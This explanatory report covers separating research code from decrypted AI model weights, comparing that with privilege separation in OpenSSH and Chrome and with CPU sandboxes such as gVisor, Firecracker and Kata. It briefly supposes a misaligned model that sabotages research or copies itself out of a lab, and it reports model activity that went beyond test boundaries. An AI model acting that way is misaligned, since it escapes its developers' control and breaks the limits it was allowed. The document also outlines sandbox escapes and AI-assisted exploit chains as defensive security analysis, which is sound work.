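# Separating research and orchestration code from decrypted model weights

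## The code that runs next to decrypted weights

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Anyone who copies the finished weights and has enough computers can run the model and train away any restrictions its developer built in.

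Developers therefore encrypt weights in storage. They have to decrypt them to run the model, because arithmetic on encrypted numbers, though possible, is far too slow. So whenever a company trains, tests or serves a model, some machine holds the weights in plaintext, a form that software can copy and use. The program that controls that machine is typically large and mostly Python. A small part of it does the model's arithmetic. The rest includes research code, which defines and steers experiments and changes often; the libraries it imports; and orchestration code, which schedules, starts and monitors jobs and supplies their data. All of this code usually runs with the same access, so a flaw in a library for drawing progress bars can expose the weights, just as a flaw in the code that loads them can.

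Separating research and orchestration code from decrypted weights means restructuring the code so that most of it runs where it cannot read them. The weight boundary separates that code from weight processes, which are programs that hold decrypted weights in their own memory or through a GPU they control. Whether the separation is practical depends on how much research needs to read the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argued that "most use cases do not require flexible read access to the full weights". This is informed opinion based on expert interviews and published sources, and RAND did not test the idea on a working research codebase.

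### From storage to the GPU

The example model is imaginary and has 1 trillion weights of 2 bytes each, or 2 terabytes (TB) in total. It trains on 1,024 hosts (servers with their own operating systems), each with eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Each training step takes 20 seconds and processes 16 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The model's vocabulary contains 128,000 possible tokens. Its layer width is 16,384, which means that 16,384 numbers represent each token as it passes between layers.

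The weights start out as encrypted files. RAND asks for at least 256-bit encryption even at the second of its five security levels, with the keys in a separate key management system, so a thief who takes only the disks gets noise. To load the model, a process on each host proves its identity to the key system, obtains a key, reads its share of the files and decrypts them into host memory, the ordinary memory attached to the CPU. (In many cloud set-ups the storage service does the decrypting and sends the result over an encrypted connection, which adds that service to the list of possible readers.)

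Host memory is the first place on the training machine where the weights are plaintext, and a lot of software can read them there. Every library in the process can, because Python doesn't isolate libraries from one another, so code imported to format a log shares memory with the code that holds the model. The host kernel, the core of the machine's operating system, can also read the weights, as can any administrator or debugging tool with sufficient rights. On a rented machine, the cloud provider's hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines, normally can too.

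The process then uses the GPU driver, the privileged software through which programs control a GPU, to copy the weights into GPU memory. The weights are in plaintext there too, and the small programs that run on the GPU, called GPU kernels (unrelated to the host kernel), read them directly. The process can copy them back to host memory with a single line of Python, so deleting the host's copy after loading adds very little protection. During training, the GPUs also exchange pieces of the model within a host and across the network, usually without encryption. The process also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can restart, and the plaintext weights pass through host memory again before they reach encrypted storage.

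An even split of the example model across all 1,024 hosts would leave about 2 GB on each, so a break-in confined to one host might yield only a thousandth of the model. Malicious code in a shared library could reach every part of the model, because all the hosts run the same software and have the library when the run starts.

Hardware can reduce how much code can read the decrypted weights. Confidential computing keeps a program in protected memory. According to a paper on confidential inference published by Anthropic, even the operating system's kernel cannot read that memory, debugging features are off, and the hardware can produce a signed document, called an attestation, proving which code is running. A key system can require an attestation before it releases a decryption key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories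 from the most capable states, proposes a design that goes further. Data reaches the GPU encrypted, and only the GPU decrypts it, after shutting the host out of the relevant memory. Current chips fall short of this, according to the draft, because Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected area of the CPU for their memory isolation and commercial designs do not account for physical attacks.

The trusted code base is all the code whose failure would expose the weights. Confidential computing removes the host kernel and the cloud provider's software from it, but any Python that runs inside the protected memory stays, including the research code. Attestation doesn't help much here because it identifies the code without showing that it is secure, so an attestation can be accurate even if it covers a million lines of Python with a vulnerability in them.

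Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts the codebases of leading laboratories at up to billions of lines. But that number links to an article about Google's entire company repository, and most of that code never runs near a model, so the figure is at best a loose upper bound on the code that runs next to decrypted weights. Whatever the exact number, more code gives an attacker more places to try, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights. She listed as an open problem what a radically simpler training stack would look like and how to get there in one to two years.

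Privilege separation is one way to shrink the trusted code base without rewriting everything. It splits a program so that the part exposed to attack has few permissions and must ask a small trusted part for anything else. The exposed part usually runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Suppose a script needs the example model's answers to a thousand exam questions. The script would usually load the model itself. Under privilege separation, it instead sends text to the weight process and gets text back. An attacker who takes over the script can then query the model, which is harmful but much less serious than stealing its 2 TB of weights.

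### Who would attack this code

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank defenses by the attacker they can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professional but opportunistic hackers. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 adds the standard operations of leading state agencies. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with some well below that. She said that this was her own estimate and that no laboratory publishes its level.

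The rule most relevant to research code starts at SL3, the level RAND intends for criminals and disgruntled employees rather than spies. Code that touches the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible, all of it well established. An ordinary Python training program, which imports many packages, does not come close to meeting this rule.

For the top level, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker will have zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about and the maker has not yet fixed. Even well-maintained software has many serious flaws. RAND counted 21 high-severity ones found over nine years in OpenSSL, a library that protects much of the internet's traffic. Flaws are also getting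 easier to find. Thiergart noted in her 2025 talk that someone had just used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a zero-day in the core of Linux, the operating system that most AI servers run. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework.

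An attacker can also plant a flaw instead of searching for one. The precedents RAND cites include a dependency of PyTorch, the standard library for building AI models, that was compromised in December 2022, and a backdoor discovered in March 2024 in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. RAND reports no stolen weights in either case, but a training program that imported the compromised dependency would have run the attacker's code in the same memory as the model.

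A researcher who can run any code they like in a process that holds decrypted weights can copy those weights without exploiting a flaw, and so can anyone who has taken over the researcher's laptop. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk but disagreed sharply about how to reduce it. Some thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggested resolving this by giving people narrower interfaces to the weights, which would let many researchers use a model that few of them could copy.

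Models also write some of the code that runs next to decrypted weights. Laboratories train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. Many of these tasks involve writing and running software that the people in charge have not read before it runs. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct type of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out, although version 0.1 of their draft contains no measures specific to it. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that model activity at two outside testing partners had gone beyond the boundaries of the tests.

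A weight boundary solves only part of this problem. RAND warns that strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another, so even the most careful split between processes does not protect against a bribed technician or secure a forgotten second copy of the weights. The boundary also protects only the weights. In a later report, RAND observes that the design know-how behind a model is much harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Research code is full of that know-how, so it is still worth stealing after it moves outside the boundary.

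### Three classes of research code

What matters for the boundary is what a piece of code needs, which is often much less than what it can reach today.

Weight-free code is code that never needs the weights. It includes the programs that clean and prepare training data, the graders that score a model's answers, the dashboards that plot a run's progress, and reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model attempts its tasks. All of these take in and give out only text or plain numbers. They are easy to move because the traffic is light. In the example model, the 16 million tokens in one step, at 4 bytes each, come to 64 MB every 20 seconds. Weight-free code is also the code most exposed to hostile input, because it reads documents from the open internet and runs programs that a model wrote. It is therefore dangerous to leave near the weights, and is the obvious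 code to move first.

Results-only code needs outputs that only the weights can produce, but not the weights themselves. An evaluation script needs the model's answers. Sampling code, which chooses each next token, needs the model's scores for the candidates. Most of a training loop can also run without access to the weights, even though training changes them, because that part only issues instructions to take a batch, compute the error, apply the standard update, and report the error back.

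The overhead here depends on how detailed the results are. One chosen token takes 4 bytes, while the example model's scores for its whole vocabulary, at 2 bytes each, take 256 KB, or 64,000 times as much. Detailed results also increase the security risk, since RAND lists extracting a model through its outputs among the known attack methods.

Internals code works on the weights or on the numbers that flow between a model's layers. It includes new architectures, new optimizers (the rules that turn measured errors into changes to the weights), new GPU kernels, and interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is computing by looking inside it. This code is hard to separate from the weights mainly because the researcher's idea is itself a new operation on them, so there is no existing command to call from outside. Size adds to the difficulty, since a single square matrix of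 weights at the example model's width is 537 MB.

The classes apply to code, so one person or project may move between them, even within a day. A fine-tuning script, which trains a finished model a little further, is results-only code while it uses a standard method. It becomes internals code when its author starts changing how training updates the weights.

### What the SL5 draft requires

The draft standard of March 2026 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It proposes a network with no outside connections that contains even more isolated zones called Weight Enclaves. Any system with direct access to the protected models must be inside a Weight Enclave.

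Thiergart and colleagues allow only code on an approved list to run inside an enclave. They require all code to pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it enters, and they prohibit interactive coding environments there. The signing rule also covers code on the GPUs and includes protection against combining harmless operations in harmful ways. Outside the enclaves, on the wider isolated network, experiments that have not been through full human review may run in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. This is meant particularly for automated research, in which a protected model writes experiments inside an enclave and the experiments run elsewhere.

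The draft puts all training, inference (running a model to get answers), fine-tuning and interpretability work inside enclaves. Code that doesn't use the weights can stay outside. An evaluation script presumably can too, since the draft allows outside systems to call an enclave through an interface, subject to a physical cap on how much data may leave. But a training loop must run inside whether or not it needs access to the weights. Read literally, the draft requires even a one-line change to a fine-tuning script to go through testing and signing, and it gives no estimate of how long that would take.

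Researchers could reduce this problem by working on smaller models. The draft allows lower-risk models to be kept outside the enclaves, so someone could develop an optimizer on one of those and submit only the finished version for signing. That works where results carry over from small models to large ones. It works much less well for interpretability, where researchers often want to know what a particular model is doing and usually find out by trying something, looking at the result, and trying something else. The draft lists as an open question whether its controls on GPU code are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability.

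This is a non-binding first draft. Its acknowledgments list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement. According to MATS, an AI safety research program, the SL5 team is now building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier laboratories.

### What laboratories have disclosed

Public commitments tend to specify a security level but not where research code runs. For example, Nevo interprets version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework as committing the company to SL2, which does not cover insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Anthropic's confidential inference paper is more specific about the mechanism, but it covers serving a model, where the code changes far less often than in research.

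OpenAI has said more about its research machines. Its post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described clusters that run on Kubernetes, a widely used job orchestrator. Access to stored weights required approval from several people, and outbound network traffic could go only to destinations on an approved list. For "some higher-risk tasks" OpenAI used gVisor, a sandbox that puts an extra layer between a program and the host kernel. The post did not specify which tasks, and it left room for exceptions where research needed them.

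Two years later the policy was much stricter. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after the findings about Astra. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that executes model-written or other untrusted code, and for software that an attacker could compromise through the model outputs it processes. The second requirement covers a lot of weight-free code, including graders, that few people would have thought of as running untrusted programs.

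The change disrupted OpenAI's research. The company paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks, the first time it had halted any part of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 18 a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave no separate figure for the isolation work, which it carried out alongside new network controls and security testing, so the episode shows that retrofitting a large research operation is disruptive but not how much of the disruption came from sandboxes. Both posts concern what untrusted code can reach and who can open the stored weights. Neither post describes a split inside the training program itself, between a researcher's own Python and the process that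 holds the model.

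## How OpenSSH and Chrome split trusted from untrusted code

The server in OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to a remote Linux or Unix machine, has divided its work between processes with different rights since the early 2000s. Google's Chrome browser has used a similar split since 2008 to keep web pages away from the user's files. Both programs' developers published measurements, and attackers have tested both programs ever since.

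### The monitor and the child in OpenSSH

A login server needs the rights of root, the account that controls the whole machine. It has to check passwords, open terminals, start programs as whichever user logs in, and sign messages with the host key, a private key that proves the server's identity. Before the split, a process with root rights handled each connection from start to finish, including whatever a stranger sent over the network. One error in the code that read those messages could give the stranger control of the machine.

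In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) described how they split the OpenSSH server process in two. A monitor keeps root privileges, while a child process handles all network traffic. Before it reads anything, the child switches to an otherwise unused account and confines itself to an empty directory where it cannot create files.

The child sends requests to the monitor over a private channel. Each request carries a number for its type, which the monitor looks up in a table of permitted requests. The table changes as the login proceeds. At first the child can request only a signature and public numbers that help set up encryption, and it can request each only once. It can then have the monitor check whether a username is valid, and only after that whether a password is correct. If the child sends a request that the table does not currently permit, the monitor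 shuts down.

The signature request is the closest parallel to a weight process. The child sends the monitor a hash, a short fingerprint of the data exchanged so far, and the monitor signs it with the host key and returns the signature. The child never receives the key, so an attacker who takes over the child can misuse the request but cannot steal the key.

After login, the user needs a process with the user's own rights. The existing child cannot become that process, because it lacks root rights and Unix does not let a process without them switch to another account. Instead, the child packs up its state (encryption keys, message counters, buffered data and compression history), passes it to the monitor and exits. The monitor then starts a new child, which takes on the user's identity. The new child does most of the unpacking, so that corrupted data cannot harm the monitor. The compression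 history was harder to move because it contains memory addresses that have to stay valid. Provos and colleagues, who called exporting state "messy", handled it with memory shared between the two processes. OSV's *CVE-2016-10012* (2017), an entry in a public database of flaws, describes a safety check in the shared-memory code that some compilers could leave out, which might have let an attacker in the sandboxed child gain privileges.

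Splitting OpenSSH required changing about 950 of its 44,000 lines and adding about 3,000 new ones. Many of the changes only wrapped an existing function call so that it ran in the monitor. Afterwards, 32.3% of the server's code, counting libraries, still ran with privileges, as did 25% of OpenSSH's own code. Libraries made up nearly 60% of the privileged code, most of it cryptography from OpenSSL.

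Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future errors would no longer lead to root access, assuming errors are spread evenly through the code. They examined five known flaws that could have given an attacker root, one of them in an outside compression library, and found that the split would have stopped all five. On a laptop of the time, logging in took 0.774 seconds with the split and 0.767 without it, and sending 10 MB took 1.994 seconds with it and 1.989 without. Both differences are smaller than the spread of the measurements. The split adds so little time because the channel between the two processes never carries bulk data.

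### How OpenSSH's split failed, and what its developers changed

In July 2024 OpenSSH (2024) fixed regreSSHion, a flaw in code that ran with root rights. It was a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of events, and it let someone who had not logged in run any code as root. The split gave no protection because the faulty code was on the trusted side. In the laboratory the attack took six to eight hours of continuous connections on average. By then it had worked only on 32-bit Linux systems, though the developers believed that 64-bit systems were vulnerable too. Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* described it as the first flaw of its kind in OpenSSH in nearly two decades, which is a good record for a program that strangers can reach on so many machines.

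The same release began to break the server into separate programs. In the 2003 design the child is a fork of the monitor, so it starts with a copy of the monitor's memory, including all of the privileged code and any secrets that haven't been erased. *Splitting sshd* (Miller, 2024), an announcement by one of OpenSSH's developers, describes the eventual aim as moving all privileged code into a completely separate program. The first step created a small listener that accepts connections and no longer has to understand the SSH protocol. The developers also removed the option to turn privilege separation off. In April 2025 they moved the login code into its own program, with "an entirely disjoint address space" from the code that handles the rest of the connection (OpenSSH, 2025).

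Forking can expose model weights too. Python training programs often fork helper processes to load data, and a helper forked after the model has loaded starts with a copy of any weights in its parent's host memory.

A different kind of failure appeared in November 2026, when OpenSSH servers on some Linux systems accepted logins to accounts that should never accept a password. In the 2003 design the monitor checks passwords, so if it wrongly accepts a login, the attacker gets in without breaking the separation. The release notes in *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) place the root cause outside OpenSSH. Markovic (2026), in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*, reported that the flaw came partly from a system library's behavior, that the first known attack came less than nine hours after publication, and that an attacker gained root on a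 decoy server. The trusted code base therefore includes the libraries that the trusted part uses, even if the designers of the split never touched them.

Miller wrote in the announcement of the fix, which Hansteen reproduced, that AI agents had rediscovered several flaws quickly, "sometimes within hours". As a result, OpenSSH now releases fixes more often. A weight process would need to be patched just as quickly, which would be difficult if every change must first pass the testing and signing the SL5 draft requires.

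OpenSSH's developers are still narrowing the interface. In August 2026 they limited each host key to one signature when a client asks the server to prove that it holds its keys (OpenSSH, 2026). Two months later they dealt with a gap that dated back to the original design (OpenSSH, 2026). Provos and colleagues had noted that the split would have to end at login on systems that could not pass open files between processes. On a few such systems, the process that served a logged-in user kept root rights and could get around limits on that user. The developers disabled the affected features and plan to stop supporting those systems.

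### Chrome's browser process and renderer

A browser resembles a research cluster more closely than a login server does, because it runs programs written by strangers. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes the split in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. A renderer process reads web pages, runs their JavaScript and decodes their images inside a sandbox that blocks almost all access to files. The browser process has the user's rights and manages windows, downloads, saved passwords and the network.

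Chrome's renderer turns a web page into an image. For anything else, it sends a message to the browser process, which checks whether that renderer is allowed to have what it requested. For example, a web page can upload a file only after the user has picked that file in a window that the browser process controls.

The browser process also leaves complicated formats to the renderer. For example, it downloads a tab's icon but sends it to a renderer for decoding and gets back plain pixels, so an error in the image decoder stays inside the sandbox. Similarly, a weight process could accept only token numbers and leave outside code to convert the text into them.

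Barth and colleagues tested Chromium's design against flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008. Of the 54 that let an attacker run code of their choice, 38 (70.4%) would have been in Chromium's sandboxed renderer, 11 would have been in the browser process, and five fit neither. Eight of the 11 arose because the browser did not properly check inputs before passing them to the operating system, and moving more code into the sandbox would not have prevented those. The 70% figure is an estimate based on other browsers' flaws and on the assumption that the sandbox holds. The trusted browser process was also large, with about 700,000 lines of code compared with 1,000,000 in the renderer.

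Chrome ran plug-ins such as Flash outside its sandbox, with the user's full rights, because existing plug-ins depended on those rights. Research teams would probably ask for similar exceptions, and OpenAI's 2024 post on its research machines already allowed for them.

The larger gap was in the protection between websites. The browser process let each renderer act for any website, so an attacker who took one over could read the user's cookies and saved passwords for every site. Before Chrome's first public release, its developers found a flaw in how the renderer handled XML, a common data format. The browser process blocked the resulting requests for files on the user's computer but still fetched data from other websites.

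### Site Isolation and its cost

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google closed most of that gap by giving each website its own renderer process. Spectre had made this urgent. It is a class of hardware weakness that lets code read other data in its own process, even if the browser has no bugs. On a slide in a conference talk about the project, also titled *Site Isolation*, Oskov (2019) concluded that developers must keep "data worth stealing" out of the attacker's process.

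The paper also assumed that an attacker could take over a renderer completely and forge its messages, for instance to request another site's cookies. The browser process therefore has to keep its own record of which site each renderer belongs to and check every request against it. Site Isolation launched on desktop in July 2018 as a defense against Spectre, according to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019). Chrome 77 added protection against fully compromised renderers the next year.

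Site Isolation added modest overhead for users, with 9–13% more memory use in practice and page loads slowed by less than 2.25%. But Reis and colleagues put the implementation at almost 450,000 lines of code, about 150 times what OpenSSH's split had added. Much of the difficulty came from old code that relied on direct access to every part of a page. A training program has a similar problem, since its libraries generally rely on access to the model.

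### How attackers get out of Chrome's sandbox

Attackers still break into renderers regularly. Underhill (2026), in *Google's Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026*, counted six Chrome flaws that attackers had exploited by early September, before fixes were available. The split can limit what they gain. Poireault (2026), in *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*, reported on a flaw that let a malicious page run code only inside a sandbox, so an attacker would need a second flaw to reach the user's files.

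Attackers can find such second flaws too. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) described in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* how the security company XBOW used AI agents to combine three flaws into an attack that led from an ordinary web page to code running outside the renderer's sandbox. The last flaw was a memory error in Crashpad, the component that collects crash reports. XBOW built the attack in six days in August 2026, and Google paid $250,000 for it. Dolan-Gavitt estimated that a team of four would have needed six to nine months before language models. XBOW sells this kind of testing, so the estimate may exaggerate the time saved.

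Crash reporting is easy to overlook when separating trusted from untrusted code. It is especially dangerous near decrypted weights because a crash report can include a copy of the failed process's memory, which may hold the weights.

Chrome also handles GPU work in a separate process. In 2026, PWNAI's *CVE-2026-106378* described an escape from that process on Apple computers. The process needs a system service to draw on the screen, so its sandbox allowed it to connect to that service but did not limit which operations it could request. Under some launch conditions, an attacker already running code in the GPU process could send keystrokes to the user's desktop and so start other programs.

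### What a good split requires

The trusted part should be small, counting everything it loads. OpenSSH's trusted part was 8,391 lines including libraries, while Chrome's browser process in 2008 was more than 80 times larger. If the process holding the decrypted weights imported the usual Python packages, a large amount of code would have access to the weights, which is much of the problem the split is meant to solve. Crash handlers and monitoring tools also count as trusted code if they can read that process's memory.

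The trusted code should accept only a few kinds of request, each with a fixed meaning and format, such as "score these tokens" or "run one training step on this batch". "Run this Python function" is only one kind of request, but it has no fixed meaning because it allows anything that Python can do. The escape from Chrome's GPU process came from a similar mistake, in which permission to contact a service also gave permission to use all of it.

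No secret should be on the exposed side, even briefly. For weights, this means the research process should never have a copy of the model, access to shared memory that contains weights, a decryption key, or a password that opens the checkpoint store. An attacker who takes over the process then has to attack the interface to get the weights.

Finally, the trusted part has to check every message as if an attacker wrote it. The example model has 128,000 possible tokens, so its weight process should reject any token number outside that range before it reaches the GPU, where it could cause a read from the wrong part of memory. The process should also check that the sender has permission to make the request, since a correctly formatted request for the answers to a million questions may come from a script that is allowed to ask only a thousand.

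### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

OpenSSH usually needs its host key once per connection and again for occasional key renewals, and the unprivileged child process can handle everything in between. A model, by contrast, uses its weights in every calculation, so nearly all the arithmetic has to stay on the trusted side, although the code for it may be a small part of the program.

The amount of traffic depends on where the boundary runs. If research code sends the example model whole batches, 64 MB of tokens cross in each 20-second step, or 3.2 MB per second for the entire cluster. If the boundary runs between two of the model's layers, each token becomes 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes each, and 524 GB cross in each step, 8,192 times as much. Ordinary PyTorch code issues GPU operations one at a time, so a boundary at the level of those operations would have to handle a constant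 stream of small requests. OpenSSH's negligible slowdown is therefore a fair guide only for a boundary around whole batches or whole answers. Some inference servers already use several processes, but a division made for speed doesn't necessarily keep weights away from exposed code.

Model weights take longer to steal than a host key because they are much larger. A single faulty reply could reveal a host key, but sending 2 TB of weights through a connection limited to 1 MB per second would take 23 days. The limit has to apply to the whole cluster, because if each of the 1,024 hosts could send 1 MB per second, they could send the entire model in about half an hour.

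The size of a training run also makes one of OpenSSH's best defenses impractical. OpenSSH's monitor serves a single connection, so it can shut down at the first forbidden request with little disruption. A weight process that did this would stop a training run across 1,024 hosts whenever a bug in a researcher's script caused a forbidden request. It would have to reject the request and keep running, which gives an attacker more attempts. Stopping the research process that sent the request would be a reasonable compromise.

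A signature also reveals practically nothing about the key that made it, whereas attackers can extract a model through its outputs. A process that holds model weights therefore needs limits on how many answers it gives and how detailed they are, even if its interface has no errors.

Both OpenSSH and Chrome rely on the operating system to keep one process out of another's memory. Provos and colleagues assumed that the system's interface was secure, and Reis and colleagues excluded attacks on the operating system from their paper's scope. Most of the time, weights are in GPU memory, where isolation also depends on the GPU and its driver, and the driver has flaws. Chrome's GPU process is a useful precedent, but it mainly holds access to a device, while a weight process needs the same broad access and also holds the decrypted weights.

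Internals code is the hardest to separate in these ways, because developers can't list everything it will need in advance and it needs access to the data being protected. The SSH protocol changes slowly, so OpenSSH's developers can list in advance everything the child process will need. Web pages vary far more, but Chrome can let them run almost any program because the renderer doesn't need the user's files. Internals code is like a web page whose code has to run inside Chrome's browser process.

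## Confining CPU code with gVisor, Firecracker and Kata

A flaw in the host kernel can defeat the kind of split that OpenSSH and Chrome use. gVisor, Firecracker and Kata Containers are open-source sandboxes that put another layer between a program and the host kernel. They suit code that runs on the CPU, including nearly all code that doesn't handle the weights and any script that only queries a model. Code that needs a GPU is harder to confine.

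The research code belongs inside the sandbox and the weights outside it. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, sandboxing a trusted database may bring little benefit, because an attacker who breaks into the database already has the users' data. Similarly, a sandbox around an entire training program would protect the rest of the machine but not the weights.

### Opening a file in an ordinary container

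When a Python program opens a file, it makes a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. The call, `openat`, includes the file's path. The CPU switches from user mode, which blocks privileged instructions, to kernel mode, in which code can reach all of the machine's memory. The kernel finds the file, checks the program's permissions and returns a number called a file descriptor, which the program uses to read the file.

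In an ordinary container, such as one that Docker starts, the host kernel does all of this. The program is a normal process on the host, but namespaces hide other programs' files, processes and networks from it, and cgroups cap its use of CPU and memory. A filter called seccomp can also block particular system calls. Any call that gets through the filter runs the host kernel's code, so an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw in that code to take over the host. Dirty COW was a well-known flaw of this kind in Linux. gVisor's *Security Model* describes how a program could exploit it by opening a particular file and using several threads to trigger a race condition, which gave the program control of memory that belonged to the system.

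A stricter system-call filter exposes fewer kernel flaws, but someone has to work out which calls the program needs. That is practical for a grader that always does the same thing, but much harder for a reinforcement-learning environment in which a model may install and run almost any software. gVisor's introduction to its security design notes that a filter loose enough for most programs has to expose most of the kernel.

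### The same file in gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, runs each container on a substitute kernel called the Sentry. The Sentry is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls, file systems and networking in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors.

*Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes how gVisor now intercepts system calls. When a program makes a call such as `openat`, a seccomp filter stops it before the host kernel acts on it and triggers a small handler inside the program's process. The handler writes the request into memory shared with the Sentry, which carries out the request and returns the result. On Intel and AMD chips, gVisor can then replace the program's system-call instruction with a jump to its own code, so later calls from the same place skip the filter.

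The Sentry can answer some calls without making a request to the host. If a program requests its own process number, for instance, the Sentry looks it up in a table. The Sentry originally had no access to files on the host's disk, so it sent each file request to the Gofer, a separate process with slightly more rights, which checked the request and opened the file. Since 2023, the Gofer has by default given the Sentry descriptors for the container's top-level directories, and the Sentry opens the files below them itself. Linux prevents the Sentry from leaving those directories or following a planted link out of them.

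The change made file access faster but weakened security, as gVisor (2023) acknowledged. The filter on the Sentry now has to allow calls that open files, so the sandbox depends more on Linux's own file isolation. Operators can still choose the stricter arrangement.

To reach the host, an attacker must first take over the Sentry. The attacker must then either exploit a flaw in the host kernel, using only the limited set of calls that the Sentry may make, or go through the Gofer. In most configurations, those calls do not allow the Sentry to start another program or open a network connection. The Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so the same flaw is unlikely to exist in both.

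### The same file in Firecracker and Kata

Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) built to run its customers' code, runs each program in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The `openat` call goes to this guest kernel, which looks up the path on a virtual disk. If the guest kernel already has the file's contents in memory, no request leaves the virtual machine. Otherwise, it requests disk blocks by number. The CPU then stops running the guest, and the Firecracker process on the host reads the blocks from the file that stands in for the disk.

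The CPU enforces the separation, giving the guest kernel full control inside the virtual machine but none over the host. KVM, the part of the host kernel that manages virtual machines, takes over when the guest needs something outside the virtual machine.

Firecracker's developers kept the remaining interface small. At launch in 2018, Firecracker offered only a virtual network card, a virtual disk and a one-button keyboard, according to AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology*. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) put its code at 50,000 lines, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, which is commonly used to run virtual machines on Linux. A helper called the jailer starts the Firecracker process with few privileges and in its own namespaces and cgroup. Each of the process's threads has its own seccomp filter, according to Firecracker's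 project page.

An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine. A flaw in KVM could give them direct control of the host kernel, while one in Firecracker's device code would leave them inside the jailed process, where they would need another flaw to take over the host.

Kata Containers lets Kubernetes, the job orchestrator on OpenAI's research clusters, run containers in microVMs. Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods, and Kata gives each pod its own microVM. A separate program runs the microVM. In Google's Kubernetes service, that program is Cloud Hypervisor, which has a broader scope than Firecracker. The containers in a pod share a guest kernel, so untrusted code and the grader that scores it should be in different pods.

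A Kata container can read its files from a virtual disk, as in Firecracker, or from a folder that the host shares with the guest. With a shared folder, opening a file often requires leaving the virtual machine so that a host process can look up the file's path. This is slower, and it exposes another host process to attack, in addition to KVM and Cloud Hypervisor.

### Start-up time and memory

Published start times differ partly because they measure different things. AWS's figure for Firecracker covers a default-size microVM on a physical server. The figures for gVisor and Kata come from *GKE Sandbox*, Google Cloud's current documentation for sandboxes on its Kubernetes service. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed the complete start of a container whose files were already on the machine.

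| Sandbox | Google's or AWS's figure | Complete container start |
|---|---|---|
| Docker alone | – | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | under 0.2 s | 0.68 s |
| Firecracker | under 0.125 s | 2.4 s |
| Kata | about 1–2 s | 1.9 s |

*Goldilocks Isolation* was written to present a competing product, Edera, but its result for Kata agrees with Google's.

MicroVMs also use more CPU and memory. Google counts a fixed overhead of a quarter of a CPU core and 130 MiB (136 MB) of memory for each microVM pod. A thousand reinforcement-learning environments, each in its own pod, would use 250 cores and 136 GB for overhead alone. AWS puts Firecracker's overhead at under 5 MiB per microVM, but each guest also needs its own memory, 128 MiB by default. gVisor's overhead varies with use, and it can take and release memory as the program's needs change.

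The slower start matters more for shorter tasks. Two seconds add 0.3% to a ten-minute task but triple the length of a one-second test. Keeping a pool of microVMs running hides the delay but leaves CPU and memory idle.

### Why arithmetic is cheap and small files are not

Once a program is running, its overhead depends largely on how often it makes system calls. When numerical Python code multiplies two matrices, the CPU runs the instructions directly, because neither gVisor nor a microVM intercepts ordinary arithmetic. The *Performance Guide* reports no overhead for a program that calculates prime numbers and minimal overhead for training an example neural network on the CPU. Those tests used an older way of intercepting system calls that is much slower than gVisor's current default.

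Programs that constantly request new memory can slow down more. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one such program for 80 minutes and added a competing one every ten minutes, up to seven. Under gVisor, the program was slower than in an ordinary container from the start and slowed further as the competing programs started. Under Firecracker, it was slow while Firecracker first obtained memory from the host, but the competing programs did not affect it after that.

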